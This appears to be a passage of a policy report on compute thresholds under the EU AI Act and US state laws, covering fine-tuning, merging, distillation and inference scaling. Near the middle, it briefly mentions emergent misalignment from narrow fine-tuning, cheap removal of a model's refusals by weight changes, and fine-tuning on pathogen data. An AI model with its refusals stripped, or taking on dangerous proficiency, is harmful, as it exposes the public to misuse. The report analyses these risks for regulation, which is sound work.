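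The arrangement works only if the companies really are separate. Under the Act, a provider can be someone who has a model developed by others, so a firm that hired all three and sold the result would be responsible for the whole model. When unconnected companies improve a public model one after another, which is a normal way for open models to develop, no one has commissioned the whole model.

#### A model just under the threshold

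The last example starts with a different model, whose developer used 9×10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, and owed no assessment of systemic risk. A company in Ghent trains the model further with another 2×10^24 FLOP and publishes the new version. The total is now 1.1×10^25 FLOP, above the threshold, but the company's own training used only 22% as much compute as the original training.

If the original developer had done the same training itself, the Commission would expect a notification. Because the Ghent company did it, apparently nobody has to notify. The original developer is responsible for its own model, which is still at 9×10^24 FLOP, and the Ghent company isn't a provider. The new version exceeds 10^25 FLOP when counted under paragraph 121, so it should be presumed to have systemic risk, but no one has the resulting duties. This can happen with any original model between 7.5×10^24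 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding less than a third of the original compute is enough to take it over the threshold.

Here too, the answer would change if the original model's training compute were secret. The fallback threshold for a model without systemic risk would then apply. It is 3.3×10^22 FLOP, and the Ghent company has used 60 times that.

#### How the draft would have treated them

The AI Office's April 2025 draft would have made all these companies providers. For a model with systemic risk, it set a threshold of roughly 3×10^24 FLOP for the modification, whatever the size of the original. For other models, the modifier became a provider with systemic-risk duties if the original and later compute together exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

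| Modifier | Compute added | Share of the original | Provider under the final criterion? | Provider under the April 2025 draft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, knowing M's compute | 1.5×10^25 | 30% | No | Yes |
| Milan, not knowing it | 1.5×10^25 | Unknown to the company | Yes | Yes |
| Vienna, Porto and Riga | 1.25×10^25 each | 25% or less | No | Yes, all three |
| Ghent, knowing the original compute | 2×10^24 | 22% | No | Yes |

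Hacker and Holweg, writing about the draft, supported adding the original developer's and the modifier's compute together because it stops companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting development among several actors. The Commission dropped this rule from the final guidelines, explaining why it preferred a relative limit but not why it gave up the sum. One weakness of the sum was that it applied only if the modifier knew the original compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. If the developer didn't disclose that figure, the draft's rule would have protected modifiers from these duties, but the final text leaves them exposed.

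#### What the Commission could still do

The one-third criterion is only an indication, so the Commission could decide that a modifier below it has made a significant change. It would have a fair argument against the Milan company if the model's test results had risen sharply. It could also argue that the Ghent company changed the model's systemic risk by taking it over the threshold. The argument is weaker against the chain of companies. Riga's version may differ greatly from M, but the company could reply that most of the difference came from Vienna and Porto.

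If the Commission designates a model by decision, the duties still fall on a provider. To place them on the Milan or Ghent company, the Commission would first have to establish that the company was a provider, using the same test of significant change. It could designate the original 9×10^24 model instead, but the duties would then fall on a developer that had no part in the Ghent version.

### Whose training it was

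M's developer might keep the weights and let customers fine-tune M through an online service. A customer uploads examples, and the developer's machines adjust a private copy. According to the European Commission, whether the developer or the customer has modified the model depends on the case, and who controls the weights may be an important factor. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, an account of a later AI Office FAQ, also describes duties that shift with the level of modification and with operational control.

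If the developer counts as the modifier, the customer's version is another stage of M's lifecycle, and the developer must include it in its risk assessment. This seems fair because the developer can see the training data and refuse the job, which it can't do when a stranger downloads the weights.

Hacker and Holweg think that a company can also become a provider without any training, by putting its own name on a model. Under Article 25, a company that puts its brand on someone else's high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, and they would extend this rule to models by analogy. A firm that gave its staff an unmodified open-weight model called "PromptCompany-GPT" would then be the provider, though it could avoid this by using a made-up name instead of its own. The Commission's guidelines include no such rule, and it would be a strange basis for risk duties, since renaming M doesn't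 change what it can do.

### Two readings of the state laws

California, New York and Illinois have no one-third criterion. They count compute cumulatively, including any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This works well when one company trains and modifies the model, but it is much less clear how the count applies when a second company modifies it.

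Suppose a consultancy in Sacramento downloads M2, which was trained with 2×10^26 operations, and fine-tunes it on its own reports with 10^21 more operations. The fine-tuning would cost a few thousand dollars. There are two ways to apply the definitions.

On the broad reading, the consultancy has trained a model whose total training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, because the original run counts and the definition doesn't require the same person to have carried it out. The consultancy is therefore a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents. It may not need to publish a transparency report if its version is neither new nor substantially modified. A bank with $600 million in revenue that trained the model further for its help desk would be a large frontier developer, and would need to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

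On the narrow reading, "the developer" is the same person throughout, and that person must itself have used more than 10^26 operations. The consultancy used 10^21, so it has no duties, and M2's developer remains the only frontier developer.

A court would probably prefer the narrow reading. The definition of a frontier developer refers to compute that the person "has used", and legislators are unlikely to have wanted catastrophic-risk frameworks from companies that adjust a model for a help desk. A court could also reach the same result by relying on the word "material" and treating the consultancy's file as still M2.

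The narrow reading also leaves a gap. If another company trains M further with 6×10^25 operations, the new model's total is 1.1×10^26, but the company has used only 6×10^25 and M's developer only 5×10^25. On the narrow reading neither is a frontier developer, although M's developer would have become one by doing the same further training. In the EU, the company would clearly be a provider, because it used 120% of M's original compute.

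#### The earlier Californian bill

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have set a separate compute threshold for modifying existing models. The legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the bill defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

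Under this bill, the Sacramento consultancy's version of M2 would clearly have been a "covered model derivative", a separate class that included unmodified copies, lightly fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software. The bank's version would have been one too.

The fine-tuning threshold was a fixed number of operations, so its share of the original training compute varied. It was about 30% for a model only just above 10^26, close to the one-third threshold the Commission later set, and 15% for M2. Fine-tuning counted only if the starting model was already covered, so a company could have added 6×10^25 operations to M without its model becoming covered. Pistillo and Villalobos point out this gap. In his veto message, Newsom questioned whether a threshold should be based on cost and computation rather than on a system's actual risks.

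### Where a 15% limit comes from

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower limit. They were writing mainly about Executive Order 14110, which left unclear whether fine-tuning counted at all. Like Heim and Koessler, they thought it impractical to count every operation. They wanted to find the smallest addition of compute that reliably makes a model better, and use it to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining presented as fine-tuning.

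They started with the Chinchilla study, a 2022 paper on scaling laws from DeepMind. From its data they estimated that a model's test loss, the error in its predictions on text it hasn't seen, varies by about 1% by chance. To be 95% sure of a real improvement, they wanted the loss to fall by about 2%. They took loss to fall with compute C raised to the power −0.15. If C′ is the compute after the extra training, then

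(C′ / C)^(−0.15) = 0.98

C′ / C = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

So a developer needs 14.4% more compute, rounded up to 15%. Fine-tuning would count towards the legal threshold only above that level, and then all of it would count, whether done at once or in several steps. Counting the steps together would matter most for the chain from Vienna to Riga.

The same formula gives a predicted improvement for the other limits and examples.

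| Extra compute, as a share of the original | What it corresponds to | Predicted fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | The AI Office's draft limit, applied to M | 0.9% |
| 15% | Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal | 2.1% |
| 22% | The Ghent company | 3.0% |
| 30% | The Milan company | 3.9% |
| 33% | The Commission's criterion | 4.2% |
| 75% | Vienna, Porto and Riga together | 8.1% |

The predicted gains rise smoothly, with no jump at 15% or at a third. The 15% figure marks the point where an improvement can be distinguished from random variation, but it doesn't show whether the model can do anything new or dangerous.

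Another weakness of the derivation is that it applies the power law to the whole loss. Text is partly unpredictable, and the formula fitted in the Chinchilla study includes a minimum loss that no amount of compute can get below. Only the loss above that minimum shrinks, so cutting the total by 2% would take considerably more than 15% extra compute. A 15% threshold may therefore be too strict for further training on pre-training data, but it is probably too lenient for the kinds of training that modifiers do.

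### Reinforcement learning

Scaling laws of this kind describe a model learning to predict text. Reinforcement learning instead rewards success at tasks, so a modifier who uses it may make the model much better at mathematics or programming while hardly changing its loss on ordinary text. The exponent of 0.15 and the 15% derived from it therefore do not apply to this training.

The European Commission's research service reported that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute budget after pre-training, and Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate of 40% for OpenAI's o1. If these are shares of the total, they equal about 25% and 67% of the compute used before that stage, which would put R1 below the Commission's one-third threshold and o1 above it.

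So if an outside company had turned DeepSeek's base model into R1 in the same way, it would have used less than a third of the base model's training compute and, on compute alone, would have had no duties. R1 can work through long problems that its base model handles badly, and it would be hard to call that an insignificant change in capabilities. A company that further trained an open-weight model with as large a share of the total compute as OpenAI may have used for o1 would be a provider. The o1 figure is second-hand and tentative, but it doesn't need to be exact, since any share above 25% of the total exceeds the criterion.

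These shares are well above 14%, the largest that Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024, apart from a small robotics model. The Commission expects more modifiers to exceed a third, which will happen without any change in the rule if the shares keep rising.

It is also unclear how the compute for reinforcement learning should count. Much of it is used to generate the model's attempts, and the rest to update the weights. For a model with systemic risk, the European Commission counts whatever contributes to the model's capabilities, so both parts should count. For other general-purpose models, it counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Someone modifying a smaller model could argue that this excludes the compute for generating attempts, and so report a much lower share for the same work.

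### Small changes with large effects

A limit based on compute rests on the assumption that small amounts of training make small differences. This is mostly right for a model's general abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos cite two studies of the internals of fine-tuned models, which found that the training mainly strengthened or adjusted existing mechanisms. They also compared three families of fine-tuned models, including Minerva, which was trained on mathematics, with their originals. None had used more than 10% extra compute. The gains could be large, but mainly on narrow tasks.

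They acknowledge exceptions. One technique, which continues training with a different mixture of objectives, greatly improved a language model's results on later tasks using only 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. For M, that would be 5×10^22 to 5×10^23 FLOP, at most a thirtieth of the Commission's threshold.

The amount of compute is an even worse guide to a model's behaviour. Hacker and Holweg point to research on emergent misalignment, in which a little training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They also discuss removing a model's refusals by changing its weights, which often takes little compute. They therefore want modifiers to consider the consequences of any change, even one that uses less than a third of the original model's training compute.

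Removing refusals lets users reach what a model already learned in pre-training and teaches it nothing new, so M's developer can be expected to deal with the removal. A developer that publishes weights knows that someone will remove the refusals, so it should test M without them before release.

Responsibility is harder to assign when further training adds specialised knowledge. Someone might fine-tune M on a large collection of technical material about pathogens, using 2% of M's compute. M's developer never saw that material, and the person who used it is far below the one-third threshold. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) mention that a modifier could make a model highly proficient in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear matters, or make it forget them. Either change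 might alter the model's risk class.

The Commission's reasoning implies that M's developer can foresee the effects of modifications below a third. One way to do this would be to calculate, before release, how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change the model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for this and doubt that one will appear soon. They explain that with deep learning there is in general no guarantee that anyone can anticipate such changes before seeing the new data. This is a serious problem for the one-third criterion, which leaves responsibility with the original developer partly on the assumption that the developer can foresee these changes.

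They suggest measuring the change afterwards instead. An evaluator could compare the two models' scores across a range of abilities, or compare their answers question by question, since two models with the same score may fail on different questions. This takes more work than counting FLOP, so they also suggest experiments to find out which features of the training, such as the method, compute or amount of data, best predict the change. Regulators could then choose an indicator based on evidence about fine-tuning.

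Any such measurement still needs a cut-off. The study argues that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one, so it leaves the choice to policymakers. For now, a modifier below the one-third compute threshold that wants to be sure of its position can test its version against the original at its own expense, but the Commission has not set a figure for how much difference is significant.

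## Distillation, merging and synthetic data

Distillation requires only M's outputs, not the weights needed to train M further. A developer collects answers from M, the teacher, and trains a separate model, the student, to give similar ones. The student can acquire much of M's ability, but the 5×10^25 FLOP used to train M don't count towards the student's total under the EU guidelines, and probably don't under the American state laws. Merging also transfers ability between models, by combining their weights, but the European Commission does count the earlier training in that case.

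### From teacher to student

The developer runs the teacher on prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. The developer then filters the answers, for instance by running the code and keeping only what works, and trains the student on those that remain. If the developer has the teacher's weights, it can also record the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which is more informative than the text alone. Customers of a paid service usually get only the text.

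Distillation saves compute because the student trains only on successful attempts, whereas a model that learns by reinforcement learning may fail at a problem many times before it finds a method that works.

The student can be a new network or someone else's open-weight model. In the second case, whoever trains the student is a downstream modifier, and the one-third criterion applies to the new training.

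### Combining two sets of weights

Merging involves no training. Suppose one company has fine-tuned M on mathematics and another has fine-tuned it on law. Someone with both files can average each of the 400 billion weights in one with the corresponding weight in the other and save the results as a new model. The merged model often keeps a good part of both skills. Merging takes about 10^12 operations, roughly the number used to generate one or two tokens with M.

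Averaging the weights of two versions of a model works because both started from the same weights, so the number at a given position has much the same function in each. Abilities are encoded differently in models trained separately, so averaging their weights usually produces a useless model.

Under paragraph 121 of its guidelines, the European Commission counts the compute used to train the weights being merged, so the total for the merged version of M is 5×10^25 FLOP plus both rounds of fine-tuning. The paragraph also covers building a larger network around a smaller trained one, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20% to 76% of the compute.

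The paragraph doesn't settle whether a base model shared by two merged models counts once or twice. If two companies each add 10^24 FLOP to the same base model of 6×10^24 FLOP and the results are merged, the total is 8×10^24 FLOP if the base counts once and 1.4×10^25 FLOP if it counts twice. Counting it once makes more sense, since its developer trained it only once.

The rule also has little practical effect on third parties. Someone who merges two versions of M has done no training, so the one-third criterion doesn't make them a provider, and only providers have to calculate the total.

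### What the Commission counts

For the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Paragraphs 120 to 122 apply it to particular cases:

| Compute used for | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including samples the developer then discards | Yes |
| Training weights that the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
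| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training the teacher in distillation | No |
| Training a separate model that scores the student's attempts | No |
| Experiments in generating data that fail, whose results the developer throws away | No |
| Testing the model without improving it | No |

Synthetic data is data that a model generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. It doesn't count failed experiments, but these may be hard to distinguish from discarded samples. A developer that generates 20 datasets and uses one could describe the other 19 as either.

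For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the weights, so compute used to generate data doesn't count.

### One student, two totals

Suppose a developer uses 4×10^24 FLOP to train a student with 40 billion weights, a tenth as many as M, entirely on tokens that M generated. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, that is enough compute for about 17 trillion tokens.

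M needs about 8×10^11 operations to generate a token, and the student needs 2.4×10^11 to train on it. Generating the data therefore takes 1.3×10^25 FLOP, more than three times as much compute as the student's own training. If the developer keeps the data private, the student's total is 1.7×10^25 FLOP, and the developer must notify the Commission. If the data is public, the total for an identical student is 4×10^24 FLOP, and the developer does not have to notify the Commission.

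Few developers would train a model entirely on another model's outputs. The table's more typical cases assume that M supplied 3% of the training data, or 500 billion tokens.

| Data from M | Student's training | Generating the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, private | 4×10^24 | 1.3×10^25 | 1.7×10^25 |
| All of it, public | 4×10^24 | Not counted | 4×10^24 |
| 3%, private, every answer kept | 4×10^24 | 4×10^23 | 4.4×10^24 |
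| 3%, private, one answer in 20 kept | 4×10^24 | 8×10^24 | 1.2×10^25 |

The 5×10^25 FLOP that trained M appear in none of these totals.

The Commission leaves out the compute used to generate public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell that data from other public text. This is a good reason when a developer collects text from the web, but a poor one when it generates trillions of tokens itself and publishes them before training. Paragraph 122 makes no exception for that case. To count that compute, the Commission could rely on Recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count and doesn't distinguish between public and private data.

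Whatever the total, the student is above 10^23 FLOP, so its provider still has the ordinary duties for general-purpose models.

### How much compute distillation saves

Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at up to about a factor of ten, but their evidence comes from models released before 2025. Their main examples are language models:

- Orca, with 13 billion weights, learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.
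- TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT.
- MiniMA learned from a version of Llama 2 and used a fiftieth of the compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos draw their evidence on related techniques from reinforcement learning, where agents that learned from already trained ones matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. These figures measure different things, since shrinking a model doesn't necessarily cut its training compute by the same factor, and a student may perform much worse than its teacher. In the one comparison that holds performance constant, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones, a factor of 2.5. They note that most of the underlying experiments were not designed to measure the compute saved.

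DeepSeek published a more recent comparison in January 2025, when it released R1. It trained an existing 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, and that version solved 47.0%.

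If each example had 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 8×10^20 FLOP. That is about a fortieth of 3.3×10^22, the strictest limit the Commission applies to modifiers. This doesn't show how much compute distillation saved, because DeepSeek didn't report how much the model would have needed to reach 72.6% without a teacher.

The American companies' 2026 disclosures don't give a factor either. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says competitors can acquire abilities at "a fraction of the cost" of developing them, but gives no number. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector.

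Some evidence suggests that the saving has limits. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both accuse Moonshot of distilling their models, but Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Even if the accusations are true, Moonshot still needs a great deal of compute.

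### New York's distillation clause

New York's lawmakers addressed distillation in the version of the RAISE Act that they passed in 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a student model that a developer distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. At the prices used earlier, $5 million buys between 9×10^23 and 4×10^24 operations, so the clause would have covered students trained with about a hundredth of the general threshold.

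The act defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The clause therefore did not cover a student much weaker than its teacher. The teacher also had to meet the general threshold, which excluded any student of M, because M was too small, and any student of a student.

The clause would also have bound few outsiders. The act's duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. A start-up that distilled M2 for $6 million would have made a frontier model without having any duties under the act. The clause mattered mainly for a company that trained M2, kept it private and sold only the student. That company would have needed a safety protocol for the student before releasing it. The protocol for M2 also had to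 describe tests of whether M2 could be used to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm.

S. 8828, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the distillation clause, the definition and the test. The amended act keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts the developer's later training. The 2025 version was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after it became law and eight days before the governor signed the amendment. New York may therefore have had a distillation rule in force for about a week.

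A regulator could still argue that a student model is a "material modification" of its teacher, so the teacher's compute should count toward the threshold. The argument is weak because distillation leaves the teacher's weights unchanged, and weaker still in New York, where lawmakers removed a clause on this point.

### What SB 53 leaves open

SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), doesn't mention distillation. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) argues that California may need to count the teacher's compute, because a developer could otherwise train a large teacher and release only a smaller student that the law doesn't cover. Curl expects the Department of Technology to settle this, but the department can only make recommendations.

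The route Curl describes avoids only part of the law. M2's developer still has its duties for M2. But a student trained with 4×10^24 operations isn't a frontier model, so the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it releases the student. The law encourages the company to report serious incidents the student causes but doesn't require it to.

SB 53's whistleblower rules are broader and cover foundation models of any size, so they protect a safety employee at M2's developer from retaliation for reporting a serious danger from the student.

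### Copying through outputs in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting abilities from its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service and its regional restrictions. Anthropic called distillation itself a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models.

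In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. On 8 September US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and Anthropic separately attributed campaigns to seven laboratories, EconoTimes reported. One Alibaba operation involved 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a news aggregator's summary. Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of widespread distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

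*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, reported that Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment on the June accusation. It quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation was a common way of compressing models and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian was answering a charge that Anthropic hadn't made, since its complaint was about fake accounts and competitors' use of its model. China's government warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

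Campaigns like these would hardly affect a compute count, even one that included the generation of private data. If each of the 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens and the model was the size of M, generating the tokens would have taken about 2.4×10^23 FLOP, adding 6% to the student's total in the example above.

#### Laws against copying

No law yet deals specifically with this kind of copying. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, considers the existing American laws on hacking and trade secrets probably too weak to stop campaigns with state backing. A White House memorandum has designated foreign distillation campaigns a national security threat, and Congress has two bills before it:

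- The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April 2026, the last step recorded in Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).
- Senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Congress' *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) on 5 August, and it went to the banking committee.

The Center for Data Innovation supports the House bill as a starting point but thinks its definition of extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. The bill's stated purpose is to protect "closed-source, American-owned" models, so it doesn't seem aimed at anyone who distils M, whose weights are public. Both bills are about foreign adversaries extracting abilities from American models. Such rules can punish the copying, but they don't require anyone to test the student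 model or report its incidents.

For now the companies rely mostly on blocking accounts themselves. These blocks and the new American limits on overseas data centres are delaying Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Blocking accounts doesn't stop a company from buying other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale describes as much harder to prevent. Moonshot publishes the weights of models such as Kimi K2, so abilities that it copied from a closed model could end up in a file that anyone can download.

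### Should the teacher's compute count?

The Commission gives no reason for leaving out the teacher's training, but there are good ones. The student's developer often can't know how much compute the teacher took to train. Curl points out that Alibaba hasn't disclosed this figure for Qwen, and most companies that sell access to closed models don't disclose it either. Most students are also weaker than their teachers, since developers usually distil a model to make a smaller, cheaper version. If M's compute counted in full, a student that took 10^21 FLOP to train and ran on a phone would be subject to the same duties as M.

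But a company that trained both models can't claim not to know the compute, and the exclusion applies to it as well. The Commission also requires a modifier that can't find out the original model's compute to use a fallback figure, and it could have set one for distillation too.

A student can also be weaker than M and still perform like a model at or above the EU threshold, because M's training compute is five times that threshold. If distillation reduces the compute needed by a modest factor of 2.5, a student trained with 4×10^24 FLOP would perform like an ordinary model trained with 10^25, which is the EU threshold. If the factor is ten, it would perform like one trained with 4×10^25. The phone-sized student is a fair objection to always counting the teacher's compute, but New York's 2025 clause addressed it by setting a minimum cost and requiring similar capabilities.

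The Commission can still designate a capable student model as a model with systemic risk. It would first have to learn how capable the student was, and a developer whose training compute totals 4×10^24 FLOP has no duty to notify the Commission.

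## Powerful models that the training count misses

A model trained with less compute than the EU threshold can perform like one above it if it learned from a stronger teacher model, if it uses more computing power for each answer, or if its developer got more ability out of each training operation. Unless the Commission designates such a model, its developer never has the systemic-risk duties, and neither does anyone who merely copies or runs the weights later.

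### Three ways to spend more on an answer

The simplest is repeated sampling. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. If M solves a programming problem in 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^n

which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. This works well when there is a cheap way to recognise a correct answer, such as running the program against tests. Otherwise the user can take the most common answer, which helps only if M gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If M never solves the problem, repetition achieves nothing.

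With longer reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps and can correct a mistake or change its approach before it answers. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give three reasons why developers made little use of either method with earlier language models. Those models' answers were so weak that training a better model made more sense, they handled long texts badly, and for many of the tasks people gave them, checking an answer was about as hard as producing one. These conditions changed as models improved and users turned to harder work in programming and science.

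Agent software is a program that gives a model files to read, runs the code that the model writes, returns the results and calls the model again until the task is finished. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with staff of Google DeepMind, gives Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code as an example and reports that OpenAI's o3 did substantially better with tools than without them, although its weights were the same. Years after M's release, anyone can still write better agent software for it, so M may become able to do things that its developer had no way to test.

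The same weights can perform much better when more computation is used to run them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Its final network had an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 3,055 without any search through possible moves, about the level of a human professional. With search, which runs the network thousands of times per move, its rating was 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s.

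### An exchange rate between inference and training

Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues that inference could break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. From earlier studies, he takes it that ten times more inference often improves a model as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute. His rule of thumb lies between the two. If C is the training compute and k is how many times more inference the user spends, the model performs like one trained with

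C × k^0.7

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets 10,000 times the usual inference. The formula gives about 6×10^26 FLOP, which he rounds to 10^27. The examples in this report need much less. The Ghent example starts with a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold.

| Model | To perform like | Extra inference by Ord's rule | Range from the earlier studies |
|---|---|---|---|
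| Ghent's starting model, 9×10^24 | M, 5×10^25 | 12 times | 6 to 31 times |
| M, 5×10^25 | A model at the US threshold, 10^26 | 3 times | 2 to 4 times |
| M, 5×10^25 | M2, 2×10^26 | 7 times | 4 to 16 times |
| Ord's example, 10^24 | A model at the US threshold, 10^26 | 720 times | 100 to 10,000 times |

These are averages over very different tasks, and Ord warns against relying on such formulas too heavily. Extra inference helps most on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, and where a person would also need a long time. It helps little with questions that depend on whether M has learned a particular fact.

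The gains from extra inference also level off. Ord wrote that many methods reach a plateau that extra inference cannot lift them above, so if a model like GPT-4 were given 100,000 times the usual inference, most of it might be wasted. Raising the plateau took substantial research, but it was rising quickly, and OpenAI had shown that o3 could make good use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes the usual pattern as an S-curve, where each tenfold increase in inference adds about the same number of points in the middle and much less at either end.

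In early 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos similarly estimated that 100 to 1,000 times more inference per request usually let a developer reach the same performance with about 100 times less training compute, and that the gains mostly stopped there. Mathematics and programming were exceptions, where 100,000 to a million times more inference replaced 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. In one set of mathematics results, ten times as many samples improved performance as much as five times the training compute, which almost exactly matches Ord's 0.7.

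Both estimates rely on the same 2023 study, which Villalobos co-wrote, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, Pistillo and Villalobos put normal inference at about 10^11 operations per request. A model of that size needs roughly that much for a single token, so an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would already use 1,000 times the normal amount. Their worked example also treats an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 as a factor of 1,000, when it is 10,000. The estimate is good enough to show that the effect is large, but a regulator couldn't use it to calculate whether a particular model had crossed a threshold.

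### What the extra inference costs

Pistillo and Villalobos doubted that many developers would find it economical to replace training with inference, because each answer would then cost more. That added cost is a serious obstacle for a company with millions of customers, but much less of one for someone with a few important questions.

Suppose someone runs M on 16 chips that together produce 2,000 tokens per second, and an ordinary answer takes 2,000 tokens. A thousand attempts at one question would take about 17 minutes and cost $7 to $13 at the earlier rents of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Ten thousand attempts would take under three hours and cost $67 to $133, which a person looking for one flaw in a widely used program could easily afford.

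Heavy use of inference limits how many people can run a model this way at once. Ord points out that if a new model needs 100 times more inference to perform well, its developer's chips can serve only a hundredth as many tasks on the first day. He also expected stolen or open weights to be less valuable if their users had to pay for so much computing power.

That protection is weakening, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord's later work. It estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small distilled models,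 which tend to be more brittle in other work.

Much of this saving comes from new models, so it doesn't help someone who has only M's weights. But M also gets cheaper to run as chips and the software that runs models improve. In November 2026, a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth in capacity for running AI agents at 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity itself. If M's holder gets even part of that improvement, a sum that buys 1,000 attempts this year will buy several thousand in a few years.

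High spending on a task doesn't by itself mean that someone has pushed a model beyond its usual level. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing the cost with what a person would charge for the same work. An agent that uses 100 times more tokens to write a program 100 times longer is doing a bigger job, and a rule based only on tokens per request wouldn't distinguish this from pushing the model beyond its usual level.

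### Training operations of unequal value

Inference and training are hard to separate, because a model usually has to learn how to make good use of long reasoning. Ord's *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* splits one reasoning model's improvement into two parts. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark called MATH, reinforcement learning added 6 percentage points when answer length was held fixed. It also taught the model to use reasoning up to 30 times as long, which added another 28 points. So 82% of the gain came from inference, but the model couldn't have made that part of the gain without the extra training.

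Reasoning training can take little compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI turned GPT-4o into o1 with less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, assuming that o1 started from GPT-4o. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 48% to 77%. Using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. In its early stages, then, reasoning training improved ability far more per operation than pre-training did, but the laws count both kinds of operation equally.

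A modifier could give M this kind of training and stay well below the one-third criterion. The new version would benefit from far more inference than the original could use.

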